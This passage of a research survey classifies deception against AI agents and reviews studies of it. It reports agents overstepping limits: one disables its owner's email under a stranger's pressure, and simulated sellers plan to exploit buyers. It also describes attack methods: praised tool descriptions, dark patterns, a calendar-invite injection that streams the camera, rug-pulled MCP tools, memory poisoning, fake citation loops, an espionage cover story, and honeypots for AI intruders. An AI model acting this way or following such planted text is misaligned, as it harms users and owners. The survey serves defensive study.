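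Praise such as "world-class" is harder to classify because it makes no checkable claim. If two tools are equally good, the user loses nothing when the agent picks the praised one. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested a clearer case, in which the praised tool couldn't do the job. One task needed 15 sources, and the praised search tool returned five results while its rival returned 20. GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool 8% of the time without praise and 68% with it. The praise drew the model away from the right choice, which fits decoying well.

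Praise never led Wang's two models to pick a tool that covered the wrong region or language. It worked only when the tool fell short of a numerical requirement, particularly where the agent had to convert units or the gap was small. A tool's position in the list had an even larger effect than its description. When the listings were identical, the first tool's share of selections was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. An honest list order shows the agent nothing false, so this preference for the first tool is a bias rather than a deception, though a deceiver could exploit it.

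Choices between real products seem harder to influence. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop with eight products on a page and had an AI seller rewrite one product's description. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model, but the gain was significant in only a quarter of the experiments. One likely reason is that the products also differed in price, ratings and reviews, which the agent could compare. An "Overall Pick" badge helped a product and a "Sponsored" tag hurt it, so a dishonest shop has an incentive to add the badge and omit the tag.

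Cues of this kind also influence models outside shopping. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, cites an experiment with 126,000 conversations that used requests to test models' safety rules. Established persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority, popularity and scarcity, raised compliance with these requests from 35.3% to 51.3%.

Screen elements can also steer an agent. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on dark patterns, which are website designs that push users towards something the designer wants. The tests included 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on copies of real ones. The designs steered the agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of the generated tasks, compared with 31% for people. Without the designs, the unwanted outcome never occurred. On the copies of real sites, the designs steered the agents in 55.0% to 71.4%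 of tasks, compared with 33.4% for people.

Rates from the three studies show how much the size of the effect depends on the model and the choice.

| Manipulation | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten name and description (Sneh and colleagues) | DeepSeek | 20.2% | 81.6% |
| Rewritten name and description (Sneh and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 | 19.8% | 34.0% |
| Praise for an inadequate search tool (Wang) | GPT-5.4-nano | 8% | 68% |
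| Praise for an inadequate search tool (Wang) | GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 43% |
| Dark patterns on generated sites (Cuvin and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 0% | 70.8% |
| Dark patterns on generated sites (Cuvin and colleagues) | o3 | 0% | 59.6% |

The term "dark pattern" covers several kinds of deception. A bright button that pulls attention away from the option the user wants is a decoy, and such designs steered agents 47% to 66% of the time. A made-up notice that dozens of people are viewing a product is inventing, like the fake awards in Microsoft Research's market. Popularity cues worked on agents in 60% to 94% of tasks but on people in only 18%, perhaps because people have learned to discount them. A pre-ticked box for expensive delivery is closer to masking, since it works when the agent doesn't notice the charge. Obstacles, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel, were the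 most effective at 86% to 100%, but they deceive the agent only if they hide the way around them.

### Displays and ruses

US doctrine's list of deception forms provides another way to sort the same attacks. Planted test reports and injected commands are both ruses because they give the target false information. The false police car is a display, or static portrayal, in almost the original sense, because it is viewed from the air through a camera.

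For an agent that reads text, this classification has to extend the military definition of a display to cover any standing portrayal of a thing that the agent may come across, such as a product page or a shopfront. The extended definition still separates displays from ruses, because a display portrays a thing and a ruse passes on a report or an order. Fabricated citation networks and the fake servers that defenders set up for intruders are larger displays, which can make up most of what an agent sees.

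A case from March 2026 shows why form and mechanism need separate labels. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web. When asked to recommend a health bracelet, several chatbots put the nonexistent product among their top choices.

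Together, the pages were a display, because they portrayed a product and stayed in place for any chatbot to find. Each fake review was also a small ruse. The mechanism was inventing, because the tracker did not exist. Churchill's wooden battleships were also displays, but Bell and Whaley classed them mainly as mimicking because they copied real ships. If the investigators had copied an existing tracker's name and appearance, the pages would still have been a display, but the mechanism would have been mimicking.

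## How are agents misled over many steps or through several sources?

The invented fitness tracker depended on many web pages, but most of the attacks described so far need only one false page or message. Military deception usually involves a series of events, timed to reach the target before a particular decision. Some attacks on agents now work this way too.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack on an agent into seven stages. The attacker gets malicious text into the system, overcomes the model's safety rules, finds out what the agent can reach, makes the text persist, sends new commands, spreads to other systems and finally does the harm. In one demonstration, researchers put a command in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user later asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened a video-call program and secretly streamed the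 user's camera.

A deception planner would notice that the calendar attack gave the attacker no feedback. An attacker would learn how the agent was responding mainly through two stages, finding out what the agent can reach and sending it new commands. Neither the calendar attack nor an email worm that Schneier and colleagues describe demonstrated these stages, so both ran as written regardless of what the agent did.

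*AgentLAB* tests sequences of planted text that the attacker can rewrite after seeing how the agent reacts. Suppose the user wants an event added to a calendar and the attacker wants the agent to send an email. A bare command to send it would look out of place, so the attacker's text first gives the agent a reason to search the inbox, where more planted text gives it a reason to send the email. Against GPT-5.1, a single injected command succeeded 2.1% of the time and a sequence succeeded 21.5% of the time. The rate for GPT-4o rose from 62.5% to 79.9%, while the rate for Gemini 3 Flash barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt of both kinds. Because the attacker could also adapt its text, the gains aren't due to gradual steps alone.

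### Sources that earn trust and then change

Software updates can work like conditioning, in which a target stops reacting to something that has always been harmless. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP tool found in real use, postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email. According to Koi, 15 versions worked properly, and the next one added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every message to the developer's server.

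Koi presents the Postmark-MCP package as a tool that earned trust over months. However, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the package may have been harmless for only two days. The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) counted 1,643 in total.

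The developer had also copied the name and code of a genuine tool from the email company Postmark, and this may have won more trust than two days of good behaviour. The attack's primary category is therefore mimicking. Its secondary category is repackaging, because a working tool concealed the copying. Conditioning describes the order of events, which the six tactics don't cover. The target was whoever chose to install the tool. The assistant only used it and had no sign that anything was wrong.

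Security researchers call a change of this kind a "rug pull". According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, current programs don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. The catalogue also lists a slower version, in which small updates turn a harmless tool into a malicious one. The sudden change resembles the German radar jamming of 1942 as the U.S. Army describes it, and the slow one resembles the same jamming as R. V. Jones describes it.

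It is less clear that an attacker can condition the agent itself. A model with fixed weights can learn from a source's past conduct only if its context or memory contains that history, and even then it may not use it well. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models largely failed to use other agents' track records and relied on superficial cues in the current exchange. An attacker may therefore gain little from a long period of honesty.

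*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from a web search, a second AI agent and a program that runs code. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the wrong results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search.

Conditioning has a clearer target when software scores each agent on its past performance. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents vote on answers and let three of them build a good reputation before submitting wrong ones. In eight tests on programming problems, the best existing voting methods scored 78% to 82%, and a new method that also judged each current answer scored 79% to 83%. Without attacks, the best existing method averaged 79.5%, so the three attackers seem to have done little damage, although that average includes weaker groups of agents. Zhang and colleagues switched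 off debate between the agents, so the tests don't show whether a trusted attacker can persuade others.

Agents may also plan this kind of betrayal themselves. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), reputation scores were the only protection for buyers. Without being told to, every selling agent planned to exploit the end of the game, when its reputation would no longer matter. This result concerns what the agents intended, and real sellers rarely know which sale will be their last.

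### False entries that wait in memory

Memory lets an attacker separate a lie from its effect. A false document in a search collection has to be retrieved and believed. A false memory must first get into the agent's notes, so Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured three steps:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

Researchers added text to documents to make an assistant save a false note about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drink. When the note was meant to change the assistant's later actions and the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the note in 91.5% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 6.5%. The memory system then retrieved saved notes for 94% to 98% of related tasks but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. In related tasks, the models acted on 60% to 89% of the notes they received.

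Over all three steps, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Claude's resistance came mostly from the first step. When a separate program managed the memory, it stored only 5.5% of the notes. Multiplying that by the success rates of the other two steps, 94% and 60%, gives about 3%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 planted the false note on each site. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that such attacks work on real products but doesn't measure how often a new one would.

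The design of the memory system also affects how often an attack succeeds. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers added one malicious passage to a tool result during the first task in a series and did not interfere again. The passage changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. After another model had refined the wording, the range was 30% to 71%. One system, Graphiti, stored the original passage almost every time but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks.

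These agents started with empty memories. Yang and colleagues also tested agents that already had about 50 ordinary conversations in memory and then worked on several kinds of task. The attack reached a later task in 45% of runs with one system and in none with another, and it affected at most about 5% of individual tasks. An agent with a long history is therefore a harder target, because its memory holds many true entries alongside the false one.

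In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared immediate attacks with delayed ones. For the delayed attacks, they planted text during one request and checked whether it caused harm during the next. The text could stay in the conversation history, in memory or in a "skill" (a procedure the agent saves for reuse). The table gives average success rates for seven models.

| What the attacker plants | Immediate | History | Memory | Skill |
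|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

One case helps to explain the high rates for false facts. In the immediate attack, Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation before deleting a product. In the delayed version, the conversation history contained a product number supplied by the attacker. When the user later asked the model to remove a discontinued product, it deleted the product with that number. The user wanted a deletion, so the action did not look suspicious.

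Delay doesn't help the attacker against every model. GPT-5.4 followed 3.7% of immediate instructions and none from the conversation history, but about 35% of those in memory or skills. Li and colleagues adapted the planted text to each storage location, so the wording may explain some of the differences. An attack that fails at first can still succeed later. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a harmful instruction to memory, the attack succeeded in 41.0% of runs at the first opportunity and in 85.6% after further opportunities in new sessions.

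A single average means little when models and memory systems differ this much. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average of 50.46% for two agents. It also points out that agents retrieve long-term memories without checking where they came from. The category of a false memory depends on what it misrepresents. A false user preference is mainly mimicking, because it presents the attacker's wish as the user's, while a wrong product number is inventing.

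*AgentLAB* shows that an agent that resists injected commands can still be misled by false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every injection but carried out the attacker's task in 38.8% of the memory tests. The memories planted in these tests falsely justified actions the agent would normally refuse, for example by recording that the user had approved similar actions before.

### Several sources telling one story

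Jones's dilemma implies that extra sources protect a target only if the deceiver doesn't control them. Suppose each report on a glove's safety has a 20% chance of being false. If three reports come from testers whose errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are false is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three repeat one press release, the chance is still 20%. A purchasing assistant that counts the repeated press release as three independent confirmations will be much too confident in it.

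When agents exchange views, a claim from one source can appear to come from several. In an example from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), five honest agents began with the right answer and one attacker insisted on a wrong one. The agent at the centre of the network changed its answer first, and the others followed. Anyone looking only at the final answers would have seen six agents in agreement. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents may also check one another's work in a circle and treat another agent's stated confidence as independent confirmation.

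An agent's memory can also produce false confirmation. Yang and colleagues found that malicious text spread from its original entry into new ones as the agent saved notes on later tasks, so the deceiver needs to plant it only once. With the refined wording, 20% to 53% of the tasks that retrieved any malicious text retrieved both the original entry and later copies or rewrites. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may make an instruction look like an established requirement.

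Developers can build in a check for shared origins. The voting method by Zhang and colleagues limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model. With three of ten agents attacking, it averaged 61.95% on competition mathematics, compared with 54.37% for the best existing method. However, it led by almost the same margin without an attack, so the lead is weak evidence that the method resists deception. The method also starts with a list of which agents share a model, and a purchasing assistant reading product reviews has no such list.

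The evidence suggests agents don't reliably make this check on their own. *Epistemic Context Learning* found that models relied too much on other agents' opinions, even when these contradicted what the models knew. The chatbots that recommended the invented fitness tracker also accepted reviews that all came from one team. Neither case isolates the effect of the sources' independence. A direct test would keep the number of agreeing sources the same and vary only whether they had a common origin.

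An attacker can also use several sources together without repeating the same claim in each. Franklin and colleagues describe an attack that divides a harmful instruction into harmless fragments and places them in different sources. The instruction appears only when a group of agents combines the fragments, so checking each source separately wouldn't reveal it.

### What the agent already believes

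Magruder's principle holds that maintaining a belief is generally easier than changing it. The closest thing a language model has to an existing belief is the answer it gives without outside help. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, wrong tool results frequently replaced answers that the models had got right without tools. The models' written reasoning sometimes included doubts about the result, or even contained the correct answer. A model's answer can therefore be easy to change, which a planner relying on Magruder's principle wouldn't expect.

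These results don't refute the principle, because it is a comparison. Testing it would require both falsehoods that agree with a model's unaided answers and falsehoods that contradict them. A model that already accepts a falsehood needs no persuading, so for falsehoods that agree with its answers, a useful test would measure whether the deceiver's support makes the model harder to correct later.

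*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) kept the agent and task the same and varied only whether a tool returned true evidence, misleading evidence or none. Agents that kept receiving misleading evidence could do worse than agents that received none. When true evidence followed early falsehoods, performance partly recovered, so a deceiver who loses control of the conduit may lose much of the deception's effect.

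Agents may still strongly expect their tools to return true results, and deceivers can use this expectation. A corrupted search result would then exploit what the agent expects of the source, even while contradicting what the model knows about the subject. This is only one possible explanation, but it would reconcile the results with Magruder's principle and explain why an attacker can often skip earning the agent's trust.

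Experiments on framing and anchoring show that presentation can influence a model without any false claim. Franklin and colleagues cite a study of mathematically equivalent problems in which words such as "more" or "less" pushed models' answers in the direction the word implied. They also cite evidence of anchoring, in which an early and even arbitrary piece of information skews later judgments. A glove seller could exploit anchoring by mentioning a $40 list price before offering the gloves at $25. Under the coding rule, this is a sales technique and not deception if the list price is genuine, but it counts as inventing if the seller made the price up. These experiments don't test Magruder's principle, because wording can sway a model that had no settled answer.

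### Feints and demonstrations

A feint or demonstration uses an obvious threat to draw attention away from another threat. No published experiment appears to have measured this tactic against an AI agent. None of the six classes of attack that Franklin and colleagues describe resembles it. The RAID wargame included feints, but its software didn't read text or use tools.

A dishonest glove seller could create a diversion by putting a crude injected command on its product page, along with a false safety rating. The seller would expect the purchasing assistant to notice and reject the command. The command resembles a feint if obeying it would do real harm, or a demonstration if it is harmless and serves only to attract attention. In either case, the assistant might treat the page as safe after rejecting the command. A manager who received the assistant's warning might also focus on the command,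 overlook the false rating and approve the order.

The tactic could backfire, since spotting one attack might make the assistant distrust the whole page. Researchers could test this by comparing how often agents accept the false rating with and without the command. The decoy problems that slow down reasoning models are similar, but the model treats them as part of its task rather than as a threat.

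### Cover stories and social pressure

A cover story gives suspicious activity an innocent explanation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude coding agent for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Its operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. They also divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

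In this case the agent's own users deceived it through their instructions. The case counts as deception because the work would have made sense if the users had been authorised testers. Its primary category is repackaging, because the story disguised a real attack as a test. Posing as a security company was also mimicking. Dividing the work masked its overall purpose, since no single task revealed enough to contradict the story.

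*AgentLAB*'s results suggest that dividing a harmful task into steps helps the attacker. A malicious user who tried to persuade Claude Sonnet 4.5 to carry out a harmful task succeeded 27.2% of the time, compared with 73.3% when the user led the agent through a chain of tool calls that each looked harmless. For GPT-5.1, the rates were 59.8% and 94.6%. Part of the difference may be due to the number of turns allowed, which was up to 20 for the chains and only seven for persuasion.

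Social pressure can also build up without much of a story. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty researchers interact with a group of agents for two weeks in February 2026 and try to make them fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers, and they could edit their own operating instructions.

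In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, the researcher asked it to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but the researcher kept pressing. Ash eventually suggested resetting its email account, asked for confirmation and went ahead. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and Ash had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

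Each request followed naturally from the one before, as in slow conditioning. But the only false claim was that the password was real. Disabling an owner's email to protect a stranger's secret would have been an overreaction even if the password had been real, so the case doesn't count as deception under the coding rule. Other cases in the study come closer to deception, including some in which people impersonated others. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. They also gave people other than the owners direct access to the agents, which the software's security guidance advises against.

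## What happens when an agent's whole environment is staged?

An attacker who controls the agent's tools can falsify both a page and the result of checking it against another, while one who controls only a single page has to hope that the agent doesn't check.

### False answers and false trails

In a study published in April 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested this with POTEMKIN, their harness for rewriting tool results. They did about 11,000 runs, mainly with five models from 2024. Each agent could make ten tool calls per task and had no independent source to check the tool results against.

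One set of experiments falsified content. The agents judged whether factual claims were true, using search results in which up to half of the passages supported the wrong verdict. Zhan and colleagues measured the drift rate, which is the share of wrong verdicts among the runs in which the agent gave a verdict at all. Let r be the agent's verdict, y the correct one and ⊥ a refusal to decide. Then

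DR = P(r ≠ y | r ≠ ⊥).

The other set falsified the paths between documents. The agents reviewed the literature on a topic by following references through a library of 9,878 real papers. Zhan and colleagues had planted fake papers that cited one another in a circle, so an agent that followed their references came back to where it started. Let sₜ be the paper the agent visits at step t, F the set of fake papers and V the set of real ones. The entry rate is the share of runs in which the agent visits at least one fake:

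ER = P(sₜ ∈ F for some t).

The wasted share of a run is the number of visits to fake papers divided by the number of visits to any paper:

BW = |{t : sₜ ∈ F}| / |{t : sₜ ∈ V ∪ F}|.

| Model | Wrong verdicts, no attack | Wrong verdicts, half the passages false | Runs that entered the trap | Wasted share of trapped runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 58.0% | 94.6% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 36.2% | 25.3% | 51.3% |
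| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 55.3% | 5.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 76.2% | 96.1% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 66.2% | 74.7% | 72.8% |

Agents that entered a trap wasted about half their retrievals, but that was only two of about four on average. Fewer than 1% of runs went round the circle repeatedly, although the abstract describes agents collapsing into infinite loops. In 31% of runs the agent came back once and then ran out of steps, and in 27% it relied on a fake paper without circling. Convincing fakes caught agents in 55% of runs, compared with 26% for fakes with obvious faults.

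Both attacks count as inventing under the coding rule. The circle of references is also a decoy, because it draws the agent away from real papers, and following the references would have been sensible research if the cited papers had existed. The drift rate excludes runs in which the agent declined to decide, so it measures false certainty and would miss an attack that succeeded by leaving the agent unsure.

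### Why resisting one attack doesn't guarantee resisting the other

Unlike false content, a false trail works even if the agent doesn't accept its claims, as long as the agent keeps following links. DeepSeek-V3, for example, reported only medium confidence because it couldn't find the founding papers on its topic, but it kept following references from fake ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected that expected papers were missing and relied on its prior knowledge instead. Zhan and colleagues conclude that an agent's tendency to follow references mattered more than its scepticism about content.

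They also trained a simple statistical model to predict when false content would succeed and tested it on the traps, then trained one on the traps and tested it on false content. The two tests scored 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features that helped explain one kind of failure were almost no help in explaining the other.

That result supports two separate mechanisms, but Zhan and colleagues also claim that the models' rankings reverse from one attack to the other. Their figures don't show this reversal among the four models that used their tools regularly. Claude had the lowest rates on both attacks, and Qwen had the highest. Four models are too few to establish either pattern, so it is safer to conclude only that a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

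The apparent reversal comes from Llama 3, which was average at resisting false content and looked by far the best at avoiding traps. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. It looked safe because it hardly used its tools. Similarly, a purchasing assistant that never opens a supplier's page avoids false pages but is also unable to compare gloves. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating an agent that hardly uses its tools as untested.

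The same adjustment raises Claude's entry rate from 25% of all runs to 51% of the runs in which it used the library properly. The adjusted rates may be somewhat too high, because following references also takes an agent deeper into a circle.

Zhan and colleagues then repeated the main tests on five models from late 2025 and early 2026. The average drift rate fell from 58.4% to 42.5%, while the average entry rate was 72.7%, the same as for the 2024 models excluding Llama 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false content best, with a drift rate of 26.3%, but still entered 58% of the traps. Behavior after entering a trap changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 wasted only about 19% of their visits, so they seem to have entered traps often but left them sooner.

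In a smaller experiment, Zhan and colleagues wrote pairs of claims that differed only in how sure they sounded, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of the cautious true claims and 6.8% of the confident ones. Wording made little difference to false claims, and the agents accepted 45.7% of the confident ones and 43.1% of the cautious ones. An attacker could therefore weaken a true safety warning by adding a few cautious words. This would be repackaging, because it would make sound evidence look doubtful.

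The evidence for this effect is thin. Only Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 showed it, each rejecting 26.7% of cautious true claims and 6.7% of confident ones, which is consistent with 4 and 1 out of 15 claims. GPT-4o and Claude showed no difference, and Qwen rejected confident true claims slightly more often than cautious ones.

### Traps in security exercises

Golinelli and colleagues staged less of the environment and used a more closely matched control. Their AgentLSD framework, from September 2026, uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak web application to find a secret string called the flag. Each exercise had a clean version and versions with one added trap, all with the same route to the flag. Six models found the flag in 41% of 330 clean attempts. They then tested the three strongest open models on 14 traps, and GPT-5 on the five that had hurt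 those models most.

Decoys, such as a note pointing to a false administrator page or the name of a tempting file, were the most damaging traps. With decoys present, the model GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two thirds of the flags it had found on clean versions, while Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. False signs of success, which belong to the inventing category, did less harm.

But nearly every kind of trap made the models work harder. Models that still found the flag typically needed 20 more turns and 2,000 more tokens of reasoning. In one exercise, a page with a false confirmation raised the number of turns Gemma took from about 10 to about 49. Gemma still solved the exercise every time, so a test that counted only solved exercises would have missed the effect.

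Golinelli and colleagues also logged every visit to a decoy:

| Model | Trapped runs that visited a decoy | Solved after a visit | Solved without a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek visited decoys most often, but its performance did not suffer. GPT-OSS stayed on them for about 14 steps, compared with about 4 for the other two models. Golinelli and colleagues infer that robustness depends less on avoiding a decoy than on leaving it, which fits the finding that newer models wasted less in POTEMKIN. But part of the gap may arise because an agent that is already stuck has more time and reason to try odd pages. Failure may therefore lead agents to decoys as well as result from them.

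The study has no control in which the added text is harmless, so some of the extra effort may come from longer pages. Each combination had only five trials, and nobody told the agents that the exercises might contain traps.

### Decoys for AI intruders

Defenders want an intruding agent to make these same mistakes. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) presented an early system, Mantis, that set out decoys for AI intruders and planted commands in the decoys' responses. *Perry* tested decoys without such commands. In its tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as the attacker, stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of the 10 runs with each of three decoy strategies.

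Those numbers are small. If the decoys had no effect and the two thefts fell at random among the 40 runs, both would still land in the ten runs without decoys about 6% of the time. The study describes its finding as an early result. It is clearer that the decoys diverted the attacker, which directed about 90% of its commands at them under every strategy.

*Perry* also tested decoys against scripted attackers. Decoys that just sat on the network could delay these attackers but rarely stopped them from reaching their goal. Strategies that responded to contact with a decoy by restoring the machine the contact came from stopped many of them. In a network modelled on the 2017 Equifax data breach, one arrangement of decoys delayed an ordinary attacker by 49% but an attacker who already knew the layout by only 2.5%. In another network, leaking a false map, which military planners would call a ruse,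 slowed the knowledgeable attacker by an average of 54.5%.

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) released CHeaT, a tool that defends networks by planting text where an intruding agent will read it. Its three parts divide roughly along Bell and Whaley's lines. Cloaks hide real assets through misdirection, honey-tokens are fake items that attract and expose the agent, and traps keep it busy with loops and similar devices. Most of the 15 techniques contain no injected commands. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested CHeaT on 11 practice machines, and it protected all of them.

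Newer agents may be harder to keep occupied with decoys prepared in advance. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six common tactics, including some from earlier systems of this kind, on six models. On average, the planted material influenced fewer than 20% of the agents' first 20 steps. This suggests that *Perry*'s 90% figure reflects an older model or a different network, though it doesn't directly contradict the earlier success rates, because a single well-placed decoy can ruin an attack without affecting many steps.

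AgentSnare expands its decoy as the attacker explores it. When the attacker opens a file or folder that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the attacker has seen so far. A second program checks each addition against a record of everything already shown, so a password in one file still works an hour later. Across 15 web applications and four attacking models, 49.9% of the attackers' tool calls went to the decoy. When an attacker reported that it had finished, the report was based on decoy evidence 89.5% of the time. No attacker exploited a real target in up to three attempts.

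The record serves the same purpose as a written deception story, which keeps a planner's false signs from contradicting one another. In *HoneyContent*, Pappa and Roberts (2026) build their design around the story. Drawing on Bell and Whaley, they suggest making decoys part of a plausible account that is partly true. For example, a company might really be expanding its cloud services, as the news reports, while its files describe an invented network for newly hired engineers. An intruder who checked the public facts would find them correct. Pappa and Roberts believe this would persuade AI intruders as well as people, but *HoneyContent* is a position paper and includes no measurements.

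### Moving the intruder to a copy

In most of these designs, the real target stays within reach, and the defence depends on the intruder preferring the bait. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that removes this dependence. Before an attack, a language model analyses the application's code, predicts where an intruder will probe, and plans fake pages and passwords around those places. A router then monitors each visitor and, once a visitor uses a fake password, opens a fake page or attacks a predicted weak point, sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

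Roh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX as attackers. ARTEX is an attack framework that real intruders were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. The first comparison used the tasks on which the researchers had developed the defence, and the last used new tasks.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with the planned decoys and router |
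|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, original tasks | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| ARTEX, original tasks | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The defence mostly diverted ARTEX's attacks to the copy rather than stopping them. ARTEX broke into the copy in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router typically identified ARTEX within five or six requests and in less than half a minute. A second version, in which a language model added decoys during the attack, made no significant difference. ARTEX was already in the copy by the time the model began adding them, so adding decoys may matter less when a router diverts the attacker.

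The copy is mainly mimicking, because it works only by resembling the real application. Hiding the switch is masking. In Rowe's terms, the defender deceives the intruder about the effect of its commands, and Rowe gave this kind of deception his top score for defence.

The planted secrets could also deceive the person who launched the attack. In the tests with this defence, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of these it had not broken into anything. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs. The two attackers had different instructions and reported their results in different ways, so the models may not explain the difference.

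A router that can identify an intruder could also block it. Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking, so their results don't show that deceiving an intruder is better than refusing its requests. Each attacker also had a separate connection, which made it easy to follow. An intruder that kept changing its identity would appear to the router as a series of new visitors.

### Deception compared with fixing the weakness

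*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) includes the control that most of these studies lack. The service under attack was a small record-keeping system with one deliberate weakness, a debugging page that revealed a working access key. In a first trial, the decoys were placed beside this page. The attacking agent read the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. The trial had only one run under each of two decoy settings, but it illustrates why a false sign needs a conduit that the target agent uses.

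For the main experiment, Ghifiardi moved the bait to the place where the agent was bound to look. A small model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked the service 20 times in each of three conditions:

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
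| Hardened, with deception | A fake key that raises an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the weakness provided all the protection, and the fake key added detection. Without the middle condition, the experiment would have appeared to show that deception prevented 20 thefts.

Hardening had already cut thefts to zero, so deception could not improve on it. Ghifiardi's defender also knew which weakness to remove. Roh and colleagues gave their defender the application's code but no description of its weakness, and the resulting plan named the vulnerable part in only 22 of 39 cases. In all six tasks where the plan had missed it and ARTEX had succeeded without a defence, the router still caught ARTEX through a decoy or an attack somewhere else. Deception may therefore add more protection against weaknesses that the defender hasn't found, but showing this would require a comparison with blocking.

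In one trial with several agents, Ghifiardi found that the system cut off a legitimate agent that had the correct key but picked up and used the fake one. Human users rarely make this mistake. False suspicion causes problems for agents as well as defenders.

### Do agents notice?

An agent can recognise a staged environment only if it considers the possibility. *Rouxii* tested this by running the same three open models, with the same tools, against the same networks, both without any guidance on recognising honeypots and with instructions that explained how to interpret known signs of them.

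| | Without the knowledge | With the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots correctly identified | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Real service mistaken for a honeypot | 7 of 142 (4.9%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

The tools recorded the revealing evidence almost equally often in both groups, but the uninformed agents usually didn't take it as a sign of deception. Daniel and colleagues would classify this as a signal that the target received but misread.

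The 97% applies only to the three widely used open-source kinds of honeypot in the test, and the instructions covered exactly those kinds. Agents with the same instructions might do much worse against a custom-built decoy or a copy of a real application. The false alarms come from a single real service, so they are weak evidence of how often informed agents would avoid real machines in general.

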